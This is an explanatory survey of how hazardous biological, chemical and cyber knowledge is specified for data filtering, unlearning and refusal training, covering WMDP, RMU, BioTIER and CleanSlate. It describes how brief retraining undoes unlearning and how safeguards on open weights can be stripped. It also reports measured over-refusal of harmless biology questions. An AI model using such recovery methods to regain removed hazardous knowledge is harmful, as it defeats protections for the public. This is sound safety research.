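# Specifying hazardous knowledge by example or by description when removing it from AI models

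## Four ways to say what a model should not know

A large language model acquires most of its factual knowledge during pretraining, the long first stage of training, in which it learns from an enormous body of text, mostly from the web. Some of that text is about biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, or about breaking into computers. Developers can try to keep such knowledge out of a model, remove it afterwards, or stop the model from passing it on to users. Each approach needs a specification, which marks the content that counts as dangerous. The specification can be a set of documents, a page of rules, a trained model that scores text, or an expert's marking scheme.

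A language model's knowledge is spread across billions of numbers, called weights, so it can't be deleted like a customer's row in a database. Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) point out in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* that nobody can cleanly locate one piece of information in the weights and cut it out. Instead, someone has to choose text, and a developer can then either train the model again without it or use an algorithm to push the model away from it.

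Their running example is a company that has to remove Spiderman from an image model. Deleting every copyrighted picture it can find would leave in photographs of people wearing Spiderman costumes at Halloween. Deleting everything to do with comic books, spiders, red, blue and the human form would probably remove Spiderman, but also much of what made the model useful. They find no obvious or appropriate way to translate such an open-ended aim into a task for an algorithm. Biology has the same difficulty, with more at stake. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) is a test of whether models refuse dangerous biology questions and answer harmless ones. Its authors argue that only a tiny fraction of biology carries catastrophic risk, and that safeguards which spare the rest are hard to build while "hazardous" has no clear definition.

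Making a removal request broad to be safe can damage knowledge the model is supposed to keep. *Confess What You Know* (2026) compared requests that were too narrow with ones that were too broad. The narrow requests left memorised text in place, while the broad ones included text the model had never memorised. This extra text did little for the forgetting and caused most of the damage.

### The four kinds

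The most direct way to specify unwanted knowledge is to collect documents, questions or conversations that somebody has labelled as examples of it. Unlearning methods, which change a trained model so that it loses chosen knowledge, usually start from examples. They take a forget set, which shows what to remove, and often a retain set, which shows what to preserve. Nobody has to describe the hazard in words, but the examples may share features that are irrelevant to it. If every document in the forget set is a journal article, the set doesn't show whether the problem is the subject or the style. People who want something removed also seldom have a forget set. In *What to Forget in Unlearning?*, Jha, Allouah and colleagues (2026) describe a requester who wants a model to stop reproducing a song but cannot know which training documents taught the model its words.

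A description states in ordinary language what is unwanted and what is allowed. It may be a single sentence or a long list of forbidden and permitted categories, which is often called a constitution. The taxonomy behind *BioTIER* is a description in three tiers. The top tier is a very narrow group of catastrophic topics, which developers should leave out of training data and models should refuse to discuss with general users. The second tier is research with both beneficial and harmful uses, which a model might discuss with verified scientists. The third is ordinary biology, which a model should never refuse to discuss. This tier deliberately includes harmless questions about alarming subjects, to show what is safe near the boundary. A description can cover things nobody has collected examples of, provided that the person or model applying it interprets it as its writers intended.

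A classifier is a model that scores whether a text belongs to the unwanted kind. A prompted classifier is a general language model that judges texts from the description with no further training, while a fine-tuned classifier has learned to judge them from labelled examples. A classifier always derives from examples or a description, but it also acts as a specification itself. When a developer filters hundreds of millions of documents, no person reads them and the classifier's scores decide which ones go into the training data, so its mistakes are in effect part of the specification.

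A rubric is a list of specific points that a human or machine grader checks a text against. An expert or a language model may write it. It is usually much narrower than a description and often fits a single question. Rubrics are mostly used in testing. For example, in *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) graded answers for harmful detail against rubrics written by a language model. When training rewards or penalises a model according to such grades, the rubric serves as the specification.

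Real systems usually combine several of these in sequence. Sharma and colleagues started from a written constitution, had a language model generate examples from it, and trained classifiers on the examples. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, started from a collection of scientific papers. They used a language model to extract a list of telling terms from the papers, then used the list to flag suspect documents. In one version of the system, a classifier trained on labelled documents then determined which flagged documents to drop. The choice between example and description therefore comes up at each step, and a system can do well at one step and badly at the next. For example, a language model may generate a lopsided set of examples from a careful constitution, and a classifier trained on them will reproduce the imbalance.

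### Removing knowledge and withholding it

Data filtering applies the specification before training, by leaving the chosen content out of the training data. Most leading developers do some basic version of this, according to *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026). Unlearning and refusal training are applied to a model that has already learned. Refusal training teaches the model to decline requests, whether or not it still has the knowledge. A developer can also leave the model unchanged and use classifiers to block dangerous questions and answers.

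Bogen and colleagues divide these methods into removal, which targets the information that has shaped a model's weights, and suppression, which targets the model's outputs. Data filtering is a form of removal, while refusal training and classifiers applied during use are forms of suppression because they leave the knowledge in the model. Bogen and colleagues class most unlearning of generative models as suppression, despite its name, because it makes unwanted outputs less likely without ensuring that the underlying information is gone.

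Experiments mostly support them. One way to test whether knowledge has been removed or only suppressed is to train the model a little further on the forbidden subject and measure how fast the knowledge returns. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, report that such retraining has consistently undone leading unlearning methods within dozens of steps, and that the best result under outside testing is several hundred. A model is unlikely to learn a branch of biology from nothing in so few steps, so the knowledge was presumably still there. Models that O'Brien and colleagues trained on filtered data resisted up to 10,000 steps.

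Filtering also has limits. A model can generalise from its training data to produce information that was filtered out. Bogen and colleagues note that a model trained without a particular phone number might still produce it, having learned what phone numbers look like. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models lacked knowledge of the subject but could still answer questions about it when the prompt contained a passage with the answer. The durability of filtering may also not carry over to other kinds of model. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026), which studied models trained on protein sequences rather than ordinary text, found that further training could reverse the filtering fairly easily.

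The right approach for a developer depends largely on who holds the weights. A company that runs a model on its own servers can keep a classifier in front of it. If the weights are public, anyone can run a copy without the classifier, and Casper and colleagues call disabling such external tools trivial. A bad specification is also easier to fix in some approaches than in others. Developers can rewrite a constitution and retrain a classifier without changing the main model. They may discover a mistake in a data filter only at the end of a long training run, and may have to train the whole model again to fix it.

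### Counting the errors

Four measures recur in the research. Recall is the share of unwanted items that a filter flags. Precision is the share of flagged items that are unwanted. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless items that the filter flags. F1 combines precision *P* and recall *R* as 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*). It ranges from 0 to 1 and is low if either precision or recall is low.

Specifying knowledge by example and by description can give different results, as an invented case on a harmless subject shows. A developer wants a model that knows nothing about beekeeping. Of 10,000 documents, 100 concern beekeeping: 60 manuals, 30 forum posts and 10 novels. One filter is a classifier whose only examples of beekeeping were manuals, and the other works from a written description.

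| Invented figures | Classifier trained on manuals | Written description |
|---|---|---|
| Manuals caught (of 60) | 57 | 50 |
| Forum posts caught (of 30) | 9 | 24 |
| Novels caught (of 10) | 1 | 6 |
| False alarms (of 9,900) | 8 | 120 |
| Recall | 67% | 80% |
| Precision | 89% | 40% |
| F1 | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| False-positive rate | 0.08% | 1.2% |
| Recall outside manuals | 25% | 75% |

The classifier flags 75 documents, of which 67 are about beekeeping. The description flags 200, of which 80 are. The classifier has a much higher F1 score. It also does better if the developer tests both filters only on manuals, catching 95% of those about beekeeping while the description catches 83%. But the classifier misses three quarters of the beekeeping documents that aren't manuals, and a developer whose test documents resemble the training examples won't discover this.

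Precision also depends on how rare the unwanted material is. Suppose beekeeping made up one document in 10,000 instead of one in 100, with recall and false-positive rate unchanged. In a million documents, the classifier would still catch 67 of the 100 about beekeeping, but it would raise about 808 false alarms, so its precision would fall from 89% to about 8%. The description's precision would fall below 1%. Dangerous text is rare on the web, so precision measured on a test set that is half dangerous and half harmless is a poor guide to how a filter will perform on a real corpus.

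Most classifiers return a score, and the developer picks the threshold above which a document counts as unwanted. Lowering the threshold catches more unwanted documents but also wrongly flags more harmless ones. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) used the threshold to control the tradeoff between safety and usefulness.

A false alarm in a data filter removes one harmless document among millions, whereas a false alarm when the model is in use denies somebody an answer. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the model that was best at refusing in *BioTIER*, correctly refused 96.4% of the questions it should have refused but answered only 76.3% of the harmless ones. If a refusal counts as a flag, that is a recall of 96.4% with a false-positive rate of 23.7%. The false-positive rate overstates how often ordinary users would be wrongly refused, because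 the harmless set deliberately includes many questions close to the boundary, where the wrong refusals clustered.

### What the specification leaves out

Every specification is meant to cover more than it shows or names. *From Domains to Instances* (2026) distinguishes requests to forget particular items that could be listed from requests to forget a domain, such as biosecurity, that is too broad to list. Even when the items can be listed, its ideal forget set includes paraphrases and logical consequences as well as the sentences in the training data.

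Unlisted content comes in three kinds. It may be familiar material in a new format or wording, like the forum posts and novels that the beekeeping classifier missed. It may be a new fact within a listed topic, such as a treatment for a bee disease that appeared after the developer collected the manuals. Or it may be a new topic, such as silkworm farming. This belongs on the list if the developer's real worry was the raising of insects for what they produce, but neither the manuals nor the word "beekeeping" covers it.

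There is no reason to expect a specification to do equally well on all of these. A new fact about bees will probably share its vocabulary with the old ones, which helps a classifier trained on examples, but a new topic may share almost none of it. A description can cover a new topic only if its writers stated the general concern and not just the instance they had in mind. The beekeeping figures measure performance only on new formats, so they can't be used to predict how well a specification would handle a new topic such as silkworms.

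*BioTIER* may have found a real gap of the last sort. The models refused almost no questions on one of its dangerous themes, and most of the 52 models answered every one. Even among the four models that refused best, this theme made up 42–45% of the dangerous questions they wrongly answered. We would expect this result if many developers had left the topic out of their specifications. They may instead have included it and the training didn't work, but outsiders have no way to check.

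### Proxies and secrecy

Hardly any public research in this field tests the removal of truly dangerous knowledge. A collection of such knowledge, assembled and checked by experts, would be very useful to an attacker. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), researchers who carry out or publish a study of AI assistance with weapons may also inadvertently break national security law or the treaties on biological and chemical weapons, and much of the relevant data is classified. Researchers therefore use proxies, meaning harmless knowledge that is closely related to the dangerous kind or stands in for it. In experiments on practical help, the proxy might be making a pharmaceutical or culturing low-risk bacteria. For factual knowledge, it is very often WMDP, a public set of multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity.

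A proxy is useful only if results on it track results on the thing it stands for. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024), which introduced the questions, gives some evidence that they meet this test. Models scored about as well on 122 sensitive biology questions that the team kept private as on the published ones, both before and after unlearning. Another limitation is harder to resolve by testing. A ready-made proxy supplies the target, so the researcher no longer has to decide where the boundary should run. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that they took performance on WMDP's biology questions as their goal and left aside the grey areas that a developer drawing a real boundary would face. Their results are good evidence of how well a filter can meet a given target, but they don't show whether anyone can choose the right target.

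Publishing the specification of a real hazard can be dangerous for much the same reason as publishing the knowledge itself. A good forget set shows an attacker what to read, and a rubric that states what a correct answer must include already contains most of the answer. Marshall and colleagues withhold the name of the theme that nearly every model answered, since naming it would show an attacker what to ask about. They would also require extra vetting even of biosecurity researchers who want access to a model's knowledge of the most dangerous tier. O'Brien and colleagues released their models but not the documents that their filter had picked out. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* describes its own main conclusion as a possible information hazard, and its release leaves out the weights, the filtered data and the code for further training.

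Such caution makes it hard to compare developers' specifications. In 2025 O'Brien and colleagues noted that several leading companies had mentioned filtering their training data, but that none had given precise details of what they removed, how much, or how they judged the result. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls for shared filters to keep weapons-relevant content out of training data, which would require developers to agree on a specification and find a way to share it safely.

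## Unlearning from a corpus of expert-chosen papers

WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy) is the best-known attempt to specify hazardous knowledge by example. Li and colleagues built this set of questions in 2024 as both a test of what a model knows and a target for unlearning. They also published a forget set and a retain set for biology and for cybersecurity.

### Questions first, then papers

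The work began with threat models, which set out the stages an attacker would go through and where a language model might help. Academics and technical consultants then wrote four-option multiple-choice questions about what an attacker would need to know, and at least two experts from different organisations checked each one. The 3,668 questions cover biology (1,273), cybersecurity (1,987) and chemistry (408). They cost over $200,000, or roughly $55 each.

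Li and colleagues sort knowledge into three bands: ordinary science that a model should keep, knowledge too dangerous to publish, and a middle band from which they draw their questions. Each question concerns something that precedes the dangerous knowledge, is close to it or forms part of it. They hope that a model that loses the middle band will also lose much of the dangerous one. They also favoured knowledge that helps an attacker over knowledge that helps a defender, because a model that forgot laboratory safety rules would be worse for everybody. Experts removed any question they considered sensitive.

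For biology, the forget set consists of 24,453 papers that the questions were based on, which the team took from PubMed, a database of biomedical research. The retain set has 60,887 papers on general biology. The team left out of it the forget papers and anything that matched keywords for the questions' topics. The retain set therefore contains little harmless work on those topics, where a model would most need examples to distinguish harmless knowledge from hazardous knowledge.

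To build the cybersecurity forget set, the team searched GitHub, a site where programmers share code, for a short list of terms. They then gave a language model a written description of the material they wanted, which asked for usable practical detail and excluded text that merely discusses hacking. The model rated each passage from 0 to 10, and the team kept only those rated 9 or higher. An unlearning method that trains on this corpus learns from examples, but the team selected those examples with a word list and a prompted classifier.

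Li and colleagues did not use the questions for unlearning. They wanted a method that could remove a whole field of hazardous knowledge after seeing a limited sample of it, whereas a person who wants a company to delete a private record can point to the record.

### How RMU works

The method, Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), acts on a model's activations, the numbers each layer passes to the next as the model reads text. It keeps a frozen copy of the original model and trains a second copy to minimise a loss with two parts.

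The forget part applies to documents from the forget set. Before training starts, RMU draws a random direction *u*, a vector of length 1, and uses the same one throughout. For every token *t* (a word or piece of a word), it takes the activations *h*′(*t*) at one chosen layer of the model in training and penalises their distance from a multiple of *u*:

forget loss = average of ‖*h*′(*t*) − *c* · *u*‖²

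The constant *c* sets the length of the target vector. Since every token has the same target, training pushes the activations for all forget text towards one meaningless point, which makes them hard for later layers to use.

The retain part applies to harmless text. It compares the activations with *h*(*t*), those of the frozen copy, and penalises any change:

retain loss = average of ‖*h*′(*t*) − *h*(*t*)‖²

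The total loss is the forget loss plus α times the retain loss. A larger α better protects general ability but weakens forgetting, and the team set it to 1,200 for their smallest model. RMU changes weights only in the chosen layer and the two before it. It alternates between biology and cybersecurity text.

An earlier version of RMU steered the activations towards a direction that was supposed to resemble a novice's understanding. Further experiments showed that the direction didn't matter and that the method worked by making the activations larger. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) also supports this. When it replaced the random vector with one associated with truthfulness, RMU still unlearned WMDP, and the model improved on a test of truthful answers. All of RMU's information about what is hazardous therefore comes from the two sets of text, not the target vector.

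The team used WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, as the retain set instead of the biology papers they had collected for it. RMU worked better when the retain text was very different from the forget text, since similar text risked teaching the model the knowledge it was meant to lose. The published results therefore come from a specialised forget set and a retain set that does little to mark the boundary between hazardous and harmless biology.

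### The scores before and after

Li and colleagues applied RMU to three open models of the time. They measured general knowledge with MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across dozens of school and university subjects. Guessing would score about 25% on all of these tests.

| Accuracy before → after RMU (%) | Zephyr-7B | Yi-34B | Mixtral-8x7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology | 63.7 → 31.2 | 75.3 → 30.7 | 74.8 → 34.0 |
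| WMDP cybersecurity | 44.0 → 28.2 | 49.7 → 29.0 | 52.0 → 30.8 |
| WMDP chemistry | 45.8 → 45.8 | 58.6 → 55.4 | 55.2 → 54.7 |
| MMLU, all subjects | 58.1 → 57.1 | 72.6 → 70.6 | 68.2 → 67.1 |
| MMLU virology | 52.4 → 25.9 | 57.2 → 22.3 | 50.0 → 34.3 |
| MMLU computer security | 65.0 → 45.0 | 84.0 → 46.0 | 80.0 → 58.0 |
| MMLU college biology | 68.1 → 63.2 | 88.9 → 84.0 | 82.6 → 81.3 |
| MMLU college computer science | 50.0 → 49.0 | 63.0 → 57.0 | 64.0 → 67.0 |

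In biology and cybersecurity, all three models ended within nine points of guessing, and overall MMLU accuracy fell by no more than two points. Three older methods did much worse on Zephyr-7B, leaving biology accuracy between 44% and 60% and lowering MMLU accuracy by 7 to 17 points. One of them, SCRUB, was already known to do poorly when the forget set lacks most of the relevant training data, as any forget set for a whole field will. Li and colleagues suggest that this may be why SCRUB failed here.

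### What the questions can test

The biology questions and the biology forget set come from the same source. A lower score shows that unlearning carried over to a different format and wording, from journal prose to multiple-choice questions, but it gives little evidence about facts that the papers don't contain. The 122 questions that the team kept private don't resolve this, because they came from the same question-writing process. The team withheld them because they were too dangerous, not because they covered anything new.

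Hu, Rostami and colleagues (2026), in *SHRED*, checked how well the forget sets cover the questions. They searched the corpus for the longer words in each correct answer and found at least one for 92.9% of the biology questions but only 46.1% of the cybersecurity questions. Many of the matches were coincidental. Of the five cybersecurity matches they inspected, only one came from a corpus that contained information relevant to the answer. In another, the shared word was "address", which had different meanings in the answer and the corpus.

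From this they estimate that the corpus teaches the answers to 10–15% of the cybersecurity questions. The estimate could be well off, because five questions are a very small sample and the search would miss answers made up of short words or numbers. Still, most of the cybersecurity answers probably aren't in the forget set.

That makes the cybersecurity result more informative than the biology one. RMU brought accuracy close to guessing even though the corpus contained few of the answers, so it affected much more than the facts in the corpus. Hu and colleagues doubt that the model forgot these answers in the ordinary sense. Some of the questions require reasoning, such as working out what a short program will print, and the researchers think RMU disrupts reasoning about the whole domain.

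Their own method, SHRED, is narrower. In each forget document, it finds the tokens that are least predictable for the model, which tend to be names, dates and technical terms. It trains the model to make those tokens less likely and to keep its other predictions unchanged. At settings that preserved general ability, this lowered cybersecurity accuracy by only about 3–5 points. If their account is right, the low scores under RMU and the small drop under SHRED both occur because most of the questions cover material that the forget set doesn't teach.

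Deeb and Roger (2024) found a similar contrast in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* when they compared RMU with gradient difference, which trains a model to predict forget text badly and retain text well. RMU did better when the forget text was related to the tested facts but didn't necessarily state them. They suggest that RMU generalises more.

*Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) reports that the original WMDP documents were difficult to use with methods other than RMU, especially in biology, so it used a language model to turn them into questions and answers. Experts don't necessarily have to choose the documents. *LLM Unlearning Without an Expert Curated Dataset* (2025) used textbook passages written by a language model and got results close to those of the expert sets, and sometimes better.

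A stricter test of new wording would keep some kinds of question out of training. *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (2026) does this with 25 facts on each topic. The forget set contains direct and reversed questions about each fact, while the test also includes indirect questions that never name the topic. One direct question is how many seconds after liftoff the Challenger broke apart. The indirect version refers only to a disaster in January 1986, so the model has to identify the event. A fact counts as forgotten only if none of the questions elicits it.

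### Where the forgetting spread

Chemistry is the closest thing in these experiments to a topic the examples didn't cover, and RMU left chemistry knowledge almost unchanged. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024) saw this in their own comparison in *Large Language Model Unlearning via Embedding-Corrupted Prompts*, where Zephyr-7B's chemistry accuracy fell only from 48.3% to 47.1%. They thought unlearning might work better in some subjects than in others, or might depend on the available data.

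The data are the more likely explanation, because there was no chemistry forget set. Li and colleagues ran unlearning experiments only on biology and cybersecurity. They considered the chemistry questions useful for measuring hazard, but weren't sure that removing the knowledge would justify the harm to a model's general abilities.

This is a good result if the model was supposed to keep its knowledge of chemistry, but it looks worse if unlearning was supposed to reach hazardous content missing from the examples. WMDP includes all three subjects because of the same concern about weapons and attacks, yet examples from two of them did nothing to remove the third. The experiment wasn't designed to test this, though, and the retain text may have helped keep unlearning from spreading to chemistry, since an encyclopaedia presumably has articles on it.

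Some of the older methods did lower the chemistry score without any chemistry examples. SSD, for example, lowered it from 45.8% to 33.8% on Zephyr-7B. But SSD also lowered the model's MMLU score by 17 points, so the drop in chemistry looks like a result of general damage. Liu and colleagues lowered the chemistry score to 26.5%, with no loss on MMLU, by making chemistry one of their targets. Their method does not change the model's weights. A classifier detects questions on the unwanted subjects, and the system garbles them before the model processes them.

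RMU also lowered accuracy in some subjects that nobody wanted to remove. On two of the three models, accuracy in introductory virology fell to about the level of guessing. Computer security lost between 20 and 38 points. College biology and college computer science, which are further from the forget sets, lost six points at most. RMU thus seems to have removed knowledge based on its subject matter rather than its danger, since it affected harmless virology, which resembles the forget papers, but missed hazardous chemistry, which doesn't.

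Li and colleagues blame the retain text for the damage to virology and computer security, because WikiText didn't specify exactly which knowledge RMU should keep. They encourage others to find methods that can use the subject-specific retain sets. It's unclear how much those sets would help in biology, because the keyword exclusion had removed much of the material closest to the boundary.

The same damage occurs when the unwanted subject isn't dangerous. Liu and colleagues tested RMU on Zephyr-7B, trying to remove economics, law and physics while keeping the closely related subjects of econometrics, jurisprudence and mathematics. Law accuracy fell from 45.0% to 27.8%, as intended, but jurisprudence accuracy also fell, from 74.1% to 37.0%. Econometrics dropped about six points and mathematics about five.

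### Forgotten or only hidden

A low score doesn't show whether unlearning removed the knowledge or only suppressed it. To look for hidden knowledge, Li and colleagues trained simple classifiers, called linear probes, to predict the answers from the unlearned models' activations. The probes did only slightly better than guessing. But when the team trained an unlearned model further on the cybersecurity forget set, its score recovered. The recovery is hard to interpret, because the extra training might have retaught the model the material.

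Deeb and Roger designed a test that avoids the problem. They begin with a strict definition of removal. Let *Y* be the answer to a question, θ the weights of the trained model and *U* the unlearning process. Removal is complete if and only if

*I*(*U*(θ); *Y*) = 0

where *I* is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. Their example is the founding of the World Health Organization in 1948. After complete removal, the weights would give no clue as to whether the year was 1948 or 1949.

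Nobody can calculate this for a large model, so researchers approximate it. They collect independent facts, so that knowing some doesn't help anyone guess the rest. They make the model unlearn all the facts, retrain it on four fifths of them, and test it on the remaining fifth. Since the retraining doesn't include the tested facts, any that the model recovers must still have been in its weights after unlearning.

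They ran the test mainly on Llama 3 8B, with 628 facts for retraining and 157 for testing. Three of their four datasets covered facts the model had learned in pretraining: the years of twentieth-century events, MMLU questions, and a version of WMDP without overlapping questions. The fourth contained invented birthdays, which they first had to teach the model. They tried RMU, gradient difference, and training on wrong answers, and limited the loss of accuracy on retained knowledge to 5%. They unlearned the facts as plain sentences and tested them as multiple-choice questions.

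Their main measure is the recovery rate, which is the unlearned model's accuracy on the tested facts after retraining, divided by the original model's accuracy after the same retraining. For knowledge from pretraining, it was at least 88% with every method. Stronger unlearning didn't help much, as retraining could still reverse RMU's forgetting of the event dates even when RMU was strong enough to cut the model's accuracy on knowledge it was meant to keep to 25%. Retraining also restored most of the lost accuracy in the RMU model that Li and colleagues had released, for which the papers and code had served as examples of what to forget.

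The facts may not be fully independent, in which case the retraining would have taught the model something about the tested ones. Deeb and Roger could check this directly only for the birthdays. A model that had never seen them reached at most 31.2% after retraining, so the other birthdays gave it very little to guess from. The birthdays were also the only set on which any unlearning held up, with recovery rates below 35% for gradient difference and for training on wrong answers. Leaks between facts can't explain RMU's high recovery rate on the birthdays, though they might explain the results on the other sets. Deeb and Roger suspect that knowledge from a short extra round of training is more superficial and so easier to erase. They advise researchers to test unlearning on knowledge from pretraining.

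In another experiment, a model had to hide some birthdays while still giving others of exactly the same kind. Unlearning reduced accuracy on the birthdays to hide to 35%, while accuracy on the ones to keep was 82%. Retraining the model on some of the hidden birthdays quickly brought accuracy on the rest back up to 83%.

The forget set contained both the retraining facts and the tested ones, so the test doesn't measure how unlearning treats unlisted facts. In one way, this makes the result worse for removal by example, because the developer had listed every tested fact and they still remained in the weights. Training on the examples seems to have taught the model to withhold a kind of answer, and retraining on a few hundred other examples of the same kind was enough to reverse that. If so, a longer or better forget set wouldn't fix the problem by itself.

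Sondej and Yang (2025), in *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*, offer an explanation for why unlearned facts return after retraining. A model can become less likely to complete "The capital of France is" with "Paris" in many ways, and most of them have little to do with France. It could get worse at processing the word "capital", for example. By their measure, unlearning this fact also weakened "The capital of Spain is Madrid" 84% as much. Retraining on other facts then restores the general abilities that were damaged, and the "forgotten" fact returns with them. In 50 unlearning runs, they found that forgetting survived retraining if it happened before the model's loss on retained text had risen by 0.1%. Whatever the model forgot after that point was usually recoverable.

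Their method is therefore meant to change only what is specific to each fact. It identifies patterns common across the forget texts, both in the activations and in the gradients (which determine how training adjusts the weights), subtracts them, and updates the weights with what is left. Sondej and Yang tested this on Llama 3.1 8B with the same kind of retraining that Deeb and Roger used. The reduction in accuracy that remained after retraining was over 30 times as large as with the best of the methods they compared it with, and general performance was damaged about a thirtieth as much. They did not include RMU in the comparison.

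This is much better evidence of removal than RMU had, but it probably makes the list of examples more important. RMU disrupted so much surrounding knowledge that it could lower scores on cybersecurity questions its forget set didn't answer. A method that removes only the listed facts loses this broader effect, as SHRED's small effect on the same questions suggests. Sondej and Yang built their forget set from the WMDP questions, writing three sentences for each, so they tested only facts they had listed.

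## Turning a removal request into a set of examples

Sondej and Yang could write their forget set from the test questions, and the WMDP team had experts to choose papers. A person who asks a company to remove something usually has neither test questions nor experts, and can give only a title, a name or a sentence. Jha and colleagues use the term "forget set curation" for turning such a request into a set of examples, and point out that most benchmarks skip this step by supplying the examples.

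Their benchmark, CleanSlate, tests this step on 4,616 songs from the Billboard Hot 100 charts of 1970 to 2025 and on 50 books. For each request, a model should stop reproducing 50 of these works word for word but still be able to recite the others and answer questions about all of them. They tested six open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters.

### How CleanSlate works

A curator program receives the request, the text of the works and a large body of web text to search, and returns a forget set of short passages. An unlearning algorithm trains the model on those passages, along with a fixed retain set of Wikipedia text. The team then measures what the edited model can still recite.

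To do so, they slide a window along each work, ten characters at a time, and split it into a 100-character prompt *x* and the 100 characters that follow, *z*. The probability that the model continues *x* with exactly *z* is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

*p*(*z* | *x*) = *p*(*z*₁ | *x*) · *p*(*z*₂ | *x*, *z*₁) · …

A passage counts as extractable if this probability is at least 0.001, or about one match to the original in a thousand random continuations. Requests include only works in which at least 5% of passages are extractable for the model in question. For Olmo-3-7B, only 38 works qualified.

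Target suppression, *F*, is the percentage by which unlearning reduces the number of extractable passages in the requested works. Collateral suppression, *R*, is the same measure for all the other works. A perfectly selective method would score 100% on *F* and 0% on *R*. The team also wrote 12,088 questions about the works, such as where the Dursleys make Harry Potter sleep, because a model that can no longer recite a book should still be able to describe what happens in it.

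### Searching for the examples

The obvious way to find examples is to search for them, and one of the curators did this with BM25, a standard formula that ranks documents by the words they share with a query and gives rare words more weight. For each work, it kept the 100 best-matching segments of a pretraining corpus and cut up to 128 passages from them. The unlearning algorithm was SimNPO, which makes the listed continuations less likely, with smaller updates as they become improbable.

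On average, this suppressed 21.4% of the extractable passages in the works requested for removal and 23.4% of those in the works the model was supposed to keep. Llama-3.1-8B lost 29% of the passages to be removed and 51% of those to be kept, while Qwen3-8B and Olmo-3-7B were affected least, losing under 3% of each. A curator that looked for exact matches instead of shared words did no better, at 21.6% and 26.2%.

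Part of the problem could be that the search corpus came from the Olmo models' training data and only approximated what the other four models were trained on. Consistent with this, Olmo-3-32B was the only model that consistently lost more of the requested passages than of the other passages. But Olmo-3-7B barely changed, even though the corpus came from its training data too.

Jha and colleagues also tried a curator that no real developer could use. It skipped the search and put every passage of the requested works into the forget set, including the ones the test would measure. Target suppression rose to 99.4%, but collateral suppression also rose, to 86.3%. Scores on six tests of general ability fell by an average of 5.5 percentage points, and Qwen3-8B lost 21.9 points on the questions about the works.

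They then ran two more algorithms on the same forget sets, using three of the models. One was RMU, the method from the WMDP work. The other, UNDIAL, trains the model to imitate a copy of itself with lowered scores for the listed words.

| Forget set | Algorithm | Target suppression | Collateral suppression | Change in general ability (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 search | SimNPO | 10.5% | 18.7% | −0.2 |
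| BM25 search | UNDIAL | 98.2% | 83.5% | −1.3 |
| BM25 search | RMU | 32.8% | 35.5% | −12.7 |
| The test passages | SimNPO | 100.0% | 84.9% | −5.1 |
| The test passages | UNDIAL | 100.0% | 84.1% | +0.1 |
| The test passages | RMU | 67.5% | 66.1% | −5.9 |

With the right algorithm, the search results were evidently good enough to suppress nearly everything in the requested works, although no combination of forget set and algorithm was selective. So the weak result with SimNPO doesn't mean the search failed to find relevant text, and a forget set can't really be rated apart from the algorithm that will use it.

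The collateral figures may overstate the damage. In Llama-3.1-8B, about 7% of the passages in the requested works were extractable before unlearning, compared with 0.3% in the other works. The extractable passages in the other works were therefore largely isolated ones, from works that the model mostly can't recite. If many of them were just above the threshold, a small change would be enough to count as suppression. Few people would miss a model's ability to recite other songs, so the figures matter mainly as a sign of how far unlearning spreads beyond the list.

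### Why a song is hard to list

Jha and colleagues attribute much of the difficulty to a work's "corpus footprint", meaning all the documents and fragments that could help a model reproduce it. They searched for "Never Gonna Give You Up" in a corpus used for a late stage of training. Exact matches of at least five words covered 94.2% of the lyrics, and matches of at least 25 words covered 56.4%. The matches came from at least 147 documents, including lyrics sites, a Python file, a newspaper report on a flash mob, a programmer's filler text and a restaurant review about a sandwich.

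Some of a work's text may also be older than the work. About a fifth of "Red Terror" by The Weeknd appears, in runs of seven words or more, in a corpus from before its release, because the song quotes a poem from 1910. His song "Drive" came out after two of the models, yet both gave a high probability to parts of its chorus, because the chorus is so repetitive that the prompt nearly contains the continuation. Those two models' training data contains no copy of the song for a curator to find.

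A forget set that contains only official copies can therefore miss much of the supporting text, while a wider one includes phrases that other works share. The results for songs and books fit this account. When the forget set contained the test passages and the algorithm was SimNPO, collateral suppression was 99.5% for songs and 66.9% for books, which share fewer stock phrases. The book figure is uncertain because a typical request included only one or two books. The team also found that extractable passages tend to occur where exact matches are dense, but this doesn't show which documents caused the model to learn them.

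CleanSlate covers only word-for-word reproduction, and its searches miss paraphrases and translations, so its percentages can't be carried over to hazardous knowledge. Hazardous knowledge is probably scattered too, and may well be more scattered, because people can state a fact in far more ways than they can quote a lyric. A collection of journal papers covers one of the places where a fact occurs. But a developer who wants to remove a fact doesn't necessarily need the documents the model learned it from. Any text that brings out the same knowledge might work, including text that a model writes.

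### Starting from a name

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Anchors to Supervision*, start from only a person's name, or a one-line description if the name is ambiguous. They think letting users submit their own forget sets is risky because the documents may be private, and because someone could submit text about another person and have that removed instead.

Their method, MAGE, builds the examples from the model's own output in four steps:

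1. It asks the model about the person ten times and extracts the people, works, places and other things that the answers mention. Each gets a score equal to the share of answers in which it appears. For real people, MAGE drops anything that scores below 0.2.
2. It asks again about each item that remains, with the person's name still in the prompt, and so builds a network of associations around the name.
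3. It takes random walks through the network, starting at the person and favouring strong links, with a penalty for places it has already visited.
4. For each link on a walk, the model writes a short statement and turns it into a question whose answer is the person's name. One asks which artist released "Blank Space" in 2014.

MAGE also writes questions about the target's neighbours, such as Ed Sheeran when the target is Taylor Swift. Some unlearning methods can use these questions as examples of knowledge to preserve.

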